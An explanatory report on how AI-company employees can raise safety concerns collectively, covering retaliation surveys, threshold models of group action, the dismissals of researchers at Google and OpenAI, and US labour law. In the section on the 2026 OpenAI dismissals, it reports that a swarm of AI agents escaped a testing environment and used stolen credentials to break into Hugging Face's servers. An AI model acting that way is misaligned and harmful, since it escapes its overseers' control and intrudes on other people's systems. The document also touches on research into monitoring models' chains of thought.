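# Collective channels for staff to raise safety concerns inside AI developers

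## Why one objector is easy to punish, and what a group changes

AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. The largest include OpenAI, Google (with its research subsidiary Google DeepMind) and Anthropic. Their staff include researchers who design and train models, engineers who build products on them, and smaller teams that test models for dangerous abilities or guard them against theft. Some employees come to believe that their employer is doing something dangerous. Whether they say so alone or as a group affects what happens to them, and may affect what the company does.

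An outside researcher can test a released model and read what the company publishes about it, but an employee may know how an unreleased model behaved in testing, whether managers cut the testing short to meet a launch date, and who objected. A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger at their organisation, internally or to an outside body. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whistleblowers can bring misconduct and systemic risks in AI development to light, but private-sector staff generally have weaker legal protection than public servants, and private companies build most of the large models.

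A collective channel lets staff raise a concern as a group, or through a standing body that acts for them, instead of one by one. The simplest is a letter that many employees sign. In 2024, current and former employees of companies building the most advanced models signed an open letter arguing for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A union is a lasting organisation of employees. Once the employer accepts it, voluntarily or under legal order (union recognition), it negotiates for a defined group of staff, the bargaining unit. A safety committee is a standing body that reviews safety matters, and management, staff or both may choose its members. An ombudsperson hears concerns in confidence and is independent of the management line.

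These arrangements could help someone who speaks up in different ways. A group letter spreads the risk of punishment across everyone who signs it, while an ombudsperson keeps the person's name from managers. A union gives its member a representative who does not report to the member's boss. Members of a safety committee raise objections as part of their job.

### The lone objector

A researcher who thinks her company is about to release a model without adequate tests can tell her manager, but she may find it hard to stay anonymous. Perhaps six people saw the test results, and only one of them had been complaining. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees for the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), 43% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that others had identified them as the source. According to *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, an account of a survey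 of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct, anonymous reporters whose names later come out may be more likely to suffer for it than those who complain openly.

Her managers also write her performance reviews, hold her emails and access logs, decide which projects she gets, and state the reason if they dismiss her. They can cite a poor appraisal or a breach of policy instead of her complaint, and over a few years most employees give some grounds for one or the other. About 400 of the federal employees reported a reprisal, or a threat of one, in the previous twelve months. Half of them said they had received a poor performance appraisal as a reprisal.

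An objector also risks losing money. AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them in instalments over several years. Anyone who leaves early usually forfeits the unvested shares, which at a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a researcher who loses her job and her manager's good reference has few other places to apply. Her colleagues own shares too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a study of outside checks on whether companies keep their own safety rules, identifies these shared rewards as a reason for self-censorship, because if everyone profits from a release or a rise in the company's value, the person who wants to delay the release is costing her friends money.

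Confidentiality rules also make a lone objector easy to punish, because they cover most of her work and are often broken in the course of it. A safety researcher might compare notes with an outside evaluator, or forward a document to a colleague on another team who turns out not to have permission to read it. Managers usually ignore such breaches, but one who searches an inconvenient employee's files has a fair chance of finding one. Fear of this can also keep staff from speaking up at all. *Third-party compliance reviews* raises the concern that staff with confidentiality agreements may withhold information even from official outside reviewers.

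Even so, a given dismissal may not be retaliation. Retaliation means harming an employee *because* they raised a concern, whether through dismissal, demotion, exclusion, loss of equity or legal threats. AI developers hold secrets whose loss could do damage, such as the files that contain a trained model, or test results that show how a model could help someone build a weapon. A company that let each employee decide alone whom to tell could not keep such secrets for long. An employee with a sound concern can still break a reasonable rule, and some concerns are unsound. In *A Word to the Wise*, Miceli, Near and Dworkin (2009) want managers to encourage reporting but accept that some whistleblowers are mistaken and that frivolous complaints waste an organisation's time. They also observe that many managers think only a tiny minority of complaints are valid, although some data suggest a much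 larger share and researchers have rarely studied the question systematically. They advise managers to investigate the alleged wrongdoing and leave the complainant alone.

Outsiders can't tell whether a company dismissed someone for breaking a rule or for dissenting. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 give opposite accounts of which happened in their case. The best evidence in such disputes would be how the company treated people who broke the same rule but had raised no concern, and usually only the employer has those records.

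### How often reporters suffer retaliation

In *Whistle-Blowing*, the management scholars Near and Miceli (1996) examined the common belief that most whistleblowers suffer retaliation. Survey estimates of the share who do range from 8% to 66%, probably in large part because researchers asked different groups of people and worded their questions differently.

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US membership organisation, has run one of the largest surveys since 1994. For ECI's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), 75,495 employees in 42 countries answered questions between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation for it. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024) gives the American results from the same round, for 2,845 employees of for-profit businesses. Of these, 46% had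 seen misconduct, 64% of the witnesses had reported it, and 49% of the reporters perceived retaliation, down from 66% in 2020. These percentages imply about 840 reporters, so sampling error alone puts the 49% within roughly three points either way. A 2024 survey by the Institute of Business Ethics found the same two figures, 49% in the United States and 46% on average worldwide. It covered over 12,000 employees in 16 countries, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024).

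Much of this retaliation is much less severe than dismissal. The most common forms in ECI's American data were colleagues or a supervisor ignoring the reporter, unwelcome assignments, verbal abuse from colleagues, and exclusion from decisions, each at 21% to 25%. The federal survey, with about 42,000 respondents, suggests a lower rate of outright reprisal. Among reporters whose identity had become known, 22% said they had suffered an actual reprisal and 13% a threat of one, while 44% said nothing had happened to them and 7% said management gave them credit. But when the Board used slightly different wording to ask about reprisals or threats over the past year, 36% said yes.

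The auditors in Miceli's survey reported the least retaliation, about 8%. Companies employ internal auditors to find misconduct, and people plausibly face less retaliation when speaking up is their assigned duty. If so, that is an argument for standing bodies whose members have the same duty.

All these figures are self-reports, and they may overstate or understate retaliation. An employee who misses a promotion may blame an old complaint when the manager had another reason and explained it badly. The Board lists this among the possible causes of perceived retaliation, along with actual reprisal. The surveys are least reliable for the worst outcomes, because their samples were not designed to include people who had been fired and were still out of work. ECI surveyed people with jobs, so it missed anyone in that position. The Board found it odd that 9% of those reporting reprisals said their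 agency had fired them, because its sample should not have included fired employees unless they had returned.

ECI's American figures are the best reason not to rely on any one percentage. The retaliation rate was 22% in 2013, 44% in ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) and 66% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have tripled in seven years, and ECI changed its questions about it during that period.

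Research on what predicts retaliation is more useful here than the overall rate. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people and concluded that the reporter's surroundings may predict retaliation better than personal traits or the kind of wrongdoing. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (Rehg, Miceli and colleagues, 2008) studied military and civilian staff at a large US base. Lack of support from others went with more retaliation for both men and women, while low power in the organisation did so only for men. The finding on support is the most relevant to collective channels, but it is a correlation, and colleagues may avoid someone because management has already started to punish them. Private sympathy from colleagues is also different from their willingness to sign a joint complaint.

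ECI has also found large differences between employers. In ECI's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015), 4% of reporters experienced retaliation at companies with the most effective ethics programmes and 53% at companies without effective ones. If employees rated the programmes themselves, the gap is probably overstated, because someone who has just suffered for using a reporting system is unlikely to call it effective. Retaliation also tends to rise along with reporting in ECI's data, so a company that only urges its staff to speak up may expose more of them to retaliation.

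### What numbers do

A dissatisfied employee can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how members of an organisation that is getting worse can either leave (exit) or stay and try to repair it by complaining or proposing changes (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so gives them more time to use voice. For an AI researcher, exit ends the risk of a bad appraisal but also ends access to the test results, and one resignation among thousands of staff does the company little harm. Employees who speak together can combine voice with the possibility of exit, since managers who ignore them have to consider that they might also leave together.

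Adding signers to a letter can lower the risk to each one. Suppose an employer can dismiss at most 5 people and picks them at random from the signers. With 10 signers, each has a 50% chance of being dismissed. With 500, the chance is 1%. This protection depends on both the limit and the random selection. Some limit is realistic because dismissing staff is expensive, but a manager can pass over all 500 for promotion at almost no expense.

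Employers also don't have to choose whom to dismiss at random. Managers can often find out who drafted the letter, sent round the link and answered questions. A group can therefore make nearly everyone safer but leave its organisers about as exposed as lone objectors. If an employer dismisses three known organisers and then two other signers at random, the organisers' risk is 100% whether the letter has 10 names or 500. With 500 names, each of the other 497 signers has a 0.4% risk.

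Getting to 500 signers is also a problem, because the early ones join when the risk is still high. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed situations like this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using riots as his main example and strikes as one of the others. Each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the person begins to see more benefits than drawbacks in joining. Granovetter expected untenured teachers, who have more to lose, to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones.

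His best-known illustration applies directly to a staff letter. Suppose 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 signs alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to sign. Those two signatures bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have signed. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the letter would end with one signature because nobody else would sign after just one person had.

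In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) is the share who have joined by time *t*, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]. The process stops when everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals think from what a crowd does. If only one of 100 employees signs a letter, that is weak evidence that the other 99 disagree with it, and even if all 100 sign, some may have been reluctant.

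Real people are less consistent than the model assumes, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the model's result less sensitive to such accidents. For example, someone who would normally wait for two others occasionally moves after one, which closes the gap. Organisers can also close it by collecting names privately and publishing them only when they have, say, a hundred, so that nobody has to be the second public signer. An existing union or committee avoids much of the problem because its members do not have to gather a crowd for every new concern.

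By the same arithmetic, a few dismissals can quiet a whole company. If the employer dismisses the one person with threshold 0 from the original 100 employees, nobody signs, although the employer has done nothing to the other 99. This silence among staff who saw others punished but were not punished themselves is called a chilling effect. It is likely to be stronger in practice than in the model, because the dismissal also raises the thresholds of everyone who hears about it.

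### Two tests

Employees stay silent out of fear, but also because they doubt that reporting a problem will get it fixed. Among US employees in the Institute of Business Ethics survey who had kept a concern to themselves, 43% cited fear for their job, and 35% did not believe that anyone would fix the problem. The federal employees cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves.

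A collective channel therefore has to protect the people who speak, including those who organise the others, and it has to change the decision. It can do one without the other. In the Institute of Business Ethics survey, 69% of US employees who had raised a concern were satisfied with the outcome, and 49% said they had suffered for raising it. Those figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% must have reported both. The reverse also happens, when a company treats every signer of a letter courteously and carries on exactly as planned.

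The evidence for the first test is what happened to the speakers' jobs, pay, equity and standing afterwards, ideally compared with what happened to colleagues who kept quiet. The second test is harder to judge, because a company that drops a project a month after a staff letter may have been about to drop it anyway, and the people who know will often have reasons to overstate or understate the staff's influence.

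## Researchers who lost their jobs at Google and OpenAI, 2020 to 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three believe the company wanted them gone because of their safety work. Both sides have published their accounts. Google and OpenAI had previously parted with other researchers in similar disputes, and the two sides disagree about the reasons in those cases too.

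### The three researchers and the Hugging Face investigation

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published after their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni (2026) describe their work at the company. Korbak and Balesni worked on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check this "chain of thought" for signs of a harmful plan. Some changes to how a company builds or trains its models make the chain of thought less informative. Korbak looked for the cause of such a decline in OpenAI's Astra models and co-wrote the company's safety strategy. Balesni also tested models for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Wang co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined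 the term "pacing", which the petition Pacing the Frontier, with 394 signers at OpenAI, later made popular.

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, because they needed information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni worked on the investigation inside OpenAI. Korbak was METR's technical contact there, so his job included telling an outside body about a serious failure by his employer.

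### What the three say happened

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the reasons Korbak and Wang say OpenAI gave them. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says OpenAI told him orally, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He and his co-authors add that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

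Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. Her mail program combined the two inboxes without showing which messages were hers. She opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

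The letter does not include any reason OpenAI gave Balesni for firing him. He had been trying to get AI companies to jointly commit to keeping their models monitorable, which involved a lot of contact with people outside the company. He and his co-authors write that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

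All three deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site that published an article on 1 September about a technique behind Astra and the concerns it raised. They say the article damaged their own efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor. They had also heard a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared. They write that OpenAI never raised it with them, so they could not answer it.

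Korbak and colleagues addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, which they describe as responsible for overseeing safety at the company. They asked OpenAI to keep its recent promise to embed outside safety auditors and, for as long as it relies on monitoring, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor. They also asked it to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. They wanted the letter to circulate widely among staff.

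### OpenAI's account, set against theirs

OpenAI's account comes from its short public statements and what it told Forlini. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quote most of the statement OpenAI issued on 9 October, the morning after the letter appeared.

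| Point | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | They violated policies on handling sensitive information |
| Seriousness | Ordinary work within their mandates, and one accidental click | A pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and a breach of trust beyond what the three have disclosed |
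| Clarity of the rules | OpenAI was still writing some of them, and conduct that was normal in September became a ground for dismissal | The policies were clear |
| Contact with METR | OpenAI told Korbak that the way he communicated with METR was the reason | It has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident |
| Speaking up | Staff will now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders | It does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, and it praises the three for speaking up |
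| Outside auditors | OpenAI may use the dismissals to justify limiting their access | It was finalising contracts with them |

These accounts overlap more than they appear to in the public argument. The three describe sharing material with outsiders and opening an executive's message, either of which a strict employer could treat as a breach. They disagree with OpenAI about whether they had permission, whether the rules were clear, and whether the company would have dismissed someone else for the same conduct.

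In its answer about METR, OpenAI also did not deny what Korbak says he heard. The company did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but it has not published its own version of the meeting. It might have objected to something specific, such as a document he sent or the account he sent it from, rather than to his talking to METR as such. In that case, Korbak could be quoting the reason correctly while OpenAI sincerely believes it dismissed him for breaching policy.

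OpenAI alleges a breach that goes beyond what the three have disclosed, but nobody outside the company can check this. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details private, including the privacy of the people involved and the secrets it says it was protecting, but it has asked the public to take the most serious part of its case on trust. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report is a partial exception because METR wrote it, but OpenAI had invited METR in.

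It is also odd that OpenAI dismissed people over such different matters at the same time. Wang's access to an executive's email had nothing to do with METR or with agreements between companies. OpenAI may have found several unrelated breaches while looking for the source of the September leak. A manager who wanted to remove three awkward people could also have found those breaches through an investigation. Knowing when the investigation began and what question it was meant to answer would help to distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI has published neither.

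It is also unclear what the three had objected to before OpenAI fired them. They worked on subjects that could embarrass or constrain the company, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that it punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. But they don't name a specific decision that OpenAI made over their objections. Retaliation is therefore harder to show than it would be for someone fired a week after filing a formal objection.

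### What followed in October and November

By the evening of 1 October, a week before the three published anything, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) had quoted a campaigner who accused OpenAI of firing "the very people hired to keep us safe". *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 31 October twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers at the company and to keep a pause on its models in place until independent oversight exists.

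The three had feared that OpenAI might abandon its work with outside assessors, but in mid-November the company announced agreements with four of them, including METR. The letter may have made the work harder to abandon, but OpenAI had promised the arrangement in September and said on 9 October that it was already finalising contracts.

By early December, no reply from the three oversight bodies had become public, nor had any lawsuit or demand for reinstatement. Wang had urged OpenAI's employees to "take a stand now", but no staff letter or other joint action in defence of the three researchers was publicly known. Some employees may have protested privately. Six years earlier, large numbers of Google staff had protested publicly over a similar dispute at their company.

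### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the harms AI systems can cause. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It described problems with these models, including the energy they use and the prejudices they pick up from text on the web. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google employees off it. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minority staff on an internal mailing list.

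In early December 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It said parts of an email she had sent were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper went to internal review a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google had often approved papers at similarly short notice. Nobody can make this sort of comparison for OpenAI in 2026. If the team was right, Google did not usually enforce the two-week rule and needed some other reason to enforce it against this paper. The reason could have been what the paper said about a profitable technology, or a sincere view that it was poor work.

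In a letter supporting Gebru, nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 people outside the company called on Google to explain its decision about the paper and to commit to research integrity and academic freedom. The employees who signed made up roughly 2% of the parent company's staff of about 135,000. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that her departure had led some employees to doubt their place at Google, and promised a review. The company finished the review in February 2021 but did not publish its findings. It announced new procedures for sensitive departures and said it would tie senior managers' pay partly to diversity goals.

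Gebru's colleagues wrote their letter after she had left, and she did not get her job back. The letter probably helped bring about the review, although heavy press coverage also put pressure on Google. Google didn't reverse its decision about the paper, which still appeared at an academic conference in March 2021.

Mitchell had defended Gebru openly. Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, and accused her of moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Ina Fried of Axios had reported in January that Mitchell had used automated scripts to search her own messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. If both accounts are accurate, Mitchell broke a rule that many companies would enforce against anyone, and she did it to collect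 evidence for a colleague's complaint. Employees who want to prove how their employer treated someone usually need the employer's documents, and gathering them can become grounds for dismissal.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo wrote in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on a team devoted to keeping AI safe and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman a few months earlier.

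Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most valuable secrets, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, a commentary that takes his side, quotes him as saying that human resources gave him an official warning for this. He says the department also told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. In interviews before his dismissal, the company asked him at length about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to OpenAI, and what he had done during the board's attempt to remove Altman.

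Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after checking it for secrets. He says this was normal practice at OpenAI then. Korbak and Balesni defended themselves in nearly the same terms two years later. Aschenbrenner also says the company told him it was dismissing him, instead of giving him another warning, because of the security memo. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

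If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, it is stronger evidence of retaliation than anything public about the three dismissals in 2026, because OpenAI tied the punishment to a report he had made to its board. However, the account rests mostly on his own word, and Izmailov's dismissal is slight evidence against retaliation. Izmailov, who worked on reasoning but had spent time on the safety team, lost his job at the same time and on the same charge, though he is not known to have raised any safety complaint.

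### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

In autumn 2026, the press also called Jacob Coxon a "whistleblower". Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic by choice that September after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days, and three senators with very different views on AI backed the same bill.

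Coxon had warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, while the council considered a package of AI bills. CBS News later reported that he reaffirmed his warning in testimony.

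His resignation was an exit, in Hirschman's sense, that he turned into a very public form of voice. His case is weak evidence about retaliation, because he had already resigned when he spoke. It suggests that one person can get lawmakers' attention without a collective channel, at least when the warning is dramatic enough. Few resignations reach so large an audience, and a researcher with a narrower concern, such as a particular test being too short, could not expect senators to take it up.

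### Why motive is so hard to prove

Five of the six researchers at the centre of these disputes (Mitchell, Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Wang and Balesni) lost their jobs over accusations of mishandling information. Gebru is the exception. OpenAI made a different kind of accusation in early 2026, when it fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to release AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO, a US radio station summarising a Wall Street Journal report. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

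One explanation is that companies use such charges as pretexts. Another is that safety researchers break information rules more often than other staff. They handle security reports, unreleased test results and accounts of embarrassing failures, and they often need to discuss them with people outside the company. A web developer at the same company may never need to contact an outside group such as METR.

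A company can dismiss safety researchers at a higher rate than other staff without retaliating against them, if they break information rules more often. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom work on safety. In one year, 40 of the safety staff and 90 of the other 900 employees break an information rule, and the company dismisses one in ten of the rule-breakers in each group, regardless of their opinions. It dismisses 4 safety researchers and 9 other employees, which is 4% of the safety staff and 1% of everyone else. To an outsider, the company seems to be singling out safety researchers. If it were retaliating, it might dismiss 8 of the 40 safety staff who broke rules, or 20%, and still only 10% of the other rule-breakers. An outsider would need the employer's records of rule-breakers who kept their jobs to tell the two cases apart.

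News coverage makes the problem worse. Newspapers and members of Congress take an interest when a company dismisses a safety researcher, but few people hear about an engineer dismissed for leaking the design of a phone app. Safety staff would therefore be overrepresented among the known cases even if companies were perfectly fair.

The innocent explanation fits the cases of Korbak and Balesni, whose work required constant contact with outsiders, and the document that Aschenbrenner sent out for comments. It does not fit Wang's case, because the access that got her into trouble came from recruiting, which staff in any department might do. It fits Mitchell's only partly, since she was reportedly searching her messages because of a dispute with her employer, not for her research.

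Even where a breach of the rules explains a dismissal, it doesn't clear the employer. Managers who usually ignore small breaches can still choose when to punish one. A manager with mixed motives might honestly believe she acted on the breach alone, even though she would have forgiven it in a colleague she found less tiresome. The chilling effect on the remaining staff may be much the same whatever the motive, because they don't know what will be punished.

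Retaliation is plausible in each of these disputes but hasn't been proven in any of them. Aschenbrenner's claim would be the strongest if a record of his dismissal meeting confirmed his account. The public evidence on the three 2026 cases doesn't justify confidence either way. OpenAI could do more than anyone else to settle them, for instance by letting an independent person read its investigation and compare it with how the company handled similar breaches.

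### Three people without a channel

The 2026 dismissals are weak evidence that acting together fails to protect staff. Although the three researchers had worked on related problems and had helped to start a joint position paper on monitoring chains of thought before joining OpenAI, they have not described making any joint complaint to the company before it dismissed them. Korbak and Wang report separate reasons for their dismissals, concerning different conduct. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI dealt with the three as individuals at about the same time.

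The researchers first acted publicly as a group in their letter of 8 October. By then they had lost access to OpenAI's systems and could no longer meet their colleagues at work. In the letter, they presented one account and one set of requests, and OpenAI replied within hours. The letter could not affect a decision that the company had already announced.

Their job descriptions did not protect them either. An assigned duty may have protected the internal auditors in Miceli's survey, but Korbak's contact with METR was also an assigned duty, and he says he lost his job over it. A duty to speak to outsiders may protect employees only if someone other than their managers can say what the duty covers. A union representative or an independent ombudsperson could have asked to see the evidence and the written rule before the guard took Korbak's badge, but none of the three researchers has mentioned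 anyone doing so.

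## What the law protects when one person speaks and when several act together

In most of the United States, a private employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract forbids the reason. Two bodies of law limit this power in ways that matter to AI staff. Whistleblower law protects a report, even from one person, based on its subject and recipient. A report that meets the legal conditions is called a protected disclosure. Labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, with or without a union. American lawyers call this concerted activity. A staff letter about a dangerous model can fall under both bodies of law, only one, or neither.

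### Section 7 and "mutual aid or protection"

Employees have a right to concerted activity for "mutual aid or protection" under section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act. The National Labor Relations Board enforces this right. An employee who thinks her employer punished her for such activity can file a charge with one of its regional offices, whose lawyers investigate and may prosecute the employer before an administrative judge. Either side can appeal to the Board's members and then to a federal court. The Board can order the employer to rehire her and make up her lost pay.

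U.S. law has long protected employees who act together without a union. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop without first making a specific demand. An employee who speaks alone can also count as acting in concert if she is trying to get colleagues to join her or is bringing management a complaint they share. The National Labor Relations Board narrowed this test in 2019 and widened it again in 2023 in *Miller Plastic*, but a letter signed by five employees easily passes either version. According to OnLabor's *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness*, the employee in that case had discussed COVID-19 with co-workers before objecting to the company's plan to stay open, and every Board member agreed that he would have passed the narrower test too.

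Whether the law protects the letter's purpose is a harder question. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978), about a paper company that stopped employees handing out a union newsletter on its property. The newsletter urged them to oppose an anti-union amendment to the state constitution and criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The company controlled neither the amendment nor the veto, but the Court protected the newsletter because both subjects bore on "employees' interests as employees". It added that some subjects would be too loosely connected to those interests to be protected, and left the Board to decide where that limit lies case by case.

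In *Sustainability Meets Solidarity*, a study of whether section 7 covers climate protest at work, Gaskins (2026) reviews later cases. Employees usually win if they were protesting about their own safety, pay or job security, even if they took the protest to a legislature, but usually lose if they were campaigning for a candidate or acting out of concern for other people.

### Is a danger to the public a working condition?

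Staff who warn about an AI model are usually worried about harm to other people. In *Five Star Transportation* (2007), school bus drivers wrote to their district to oppose a contract with a new bus company. The Board protected the drivers who feared worse pay and conditions but not those who wrote only about the children's safety, and a federal appeals court agreed. In *Orchard Park* (2004), the Board likewise held that health workers' concern for the quality of patient care fell outside section 7.

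The Board did protect an employee who testified to a state agency and the US Senate about his company's hazardous waste. The waste was going into a waterway, so the public had reason to worry, but the Board based its decision on the risk to the employees who handled the waste. AI researchers can seldom make that argument. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, its developers will be in danger along with everyone else, but not because of their jobs.

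Staff could still connect some safety complaints to their work. If a company gives its testers four days to do three weeks of testing and tells them to sign the results, they can object to the hours and to signing work they think is unsound. If a letter mixes such complaints with a warning to the public, the Board looks for its primary purpose. It once protected newsletters that attacked capitalism and recommended a history book, because they were mainly about wages and a badly heated plant. The Board has admitted it has no mathematical formula for this, so staff who write a mixed letter can't be sure in advance whether it is protected.

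Some scholars think the line is in the wrong place. As Gaskins recounts, Cynthia Estlund argued in 1992 that the law should treat any issue employees act together on as one of their interests as employees. This would protect nearly any staff letter about AI safety. It would also make it unlawful to punish two employees for jointly campaigning against almost any business decision, a much broader right than the Board has ever recognised. Neither the Board nor the Supreme Court has settled whether AI safety counts as an employee interest, but the bus drivers' case is a bad precedent for researchers who write only about public safety.

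### Disloyalty, supervisors and managers

Employees acting for a protected purpose can still lose protection because of what they say to outsiders. In the *Jefferson Standard* case of 1953, television technicians in a dispute with their station handed out flyers that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court held that section 7 did not protect such disloyalty.

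Appeals courts disagree about how far this goes. In *MikLin* (2017), sandwich-shop workers who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that sick people might be making customers' sandwiches. The Eighth Circuit, which covers part of the Midwest, held that the workers had disparaged the product and lost their protection, although the posters were about a real labour dispute. In *DIRECTV* (2016), the appeals court in Washington, D.C. gave weight to whether employees were trying to win public support or just to hurt the company. An employer can appeal against a Board order to the Washington court or to the appeals court for any area where it does business, so a national company may be able to choose the stricter court. A public letter that calls a product dangerous is therefore riskier than the same letter sent only to the directors.

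Section 7 also excludes supervisors. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or direct other employees, or who effectively recommends such actions. Because job titles don't decide who is a supervisor, a "research lead" who only coordinates a project may count as an employee, while a "senior engineer" who decides who joins the team may not. The courts have excluded managers too, who make company policy or have discretion in carrying it out. The head of a safety team who can block a release might be one. Section 7 is therefore less likely to protect people with more say over a release when they object to it.

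### The Board's position in 2026

The president appoints the Board's members, and its reading of the law tends to change with the party in power. President Trump removed a Democratic member in January 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld the removal that December. The Board lacked enough members to decide cases until January 2026. According to *A New NLRB Majority* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Taft, Republicans have had a 3–1 majority since the Senate confirmed James Macy on 7 August. This gives them the three votes that the Board traditionally requires to overrule a precedent.

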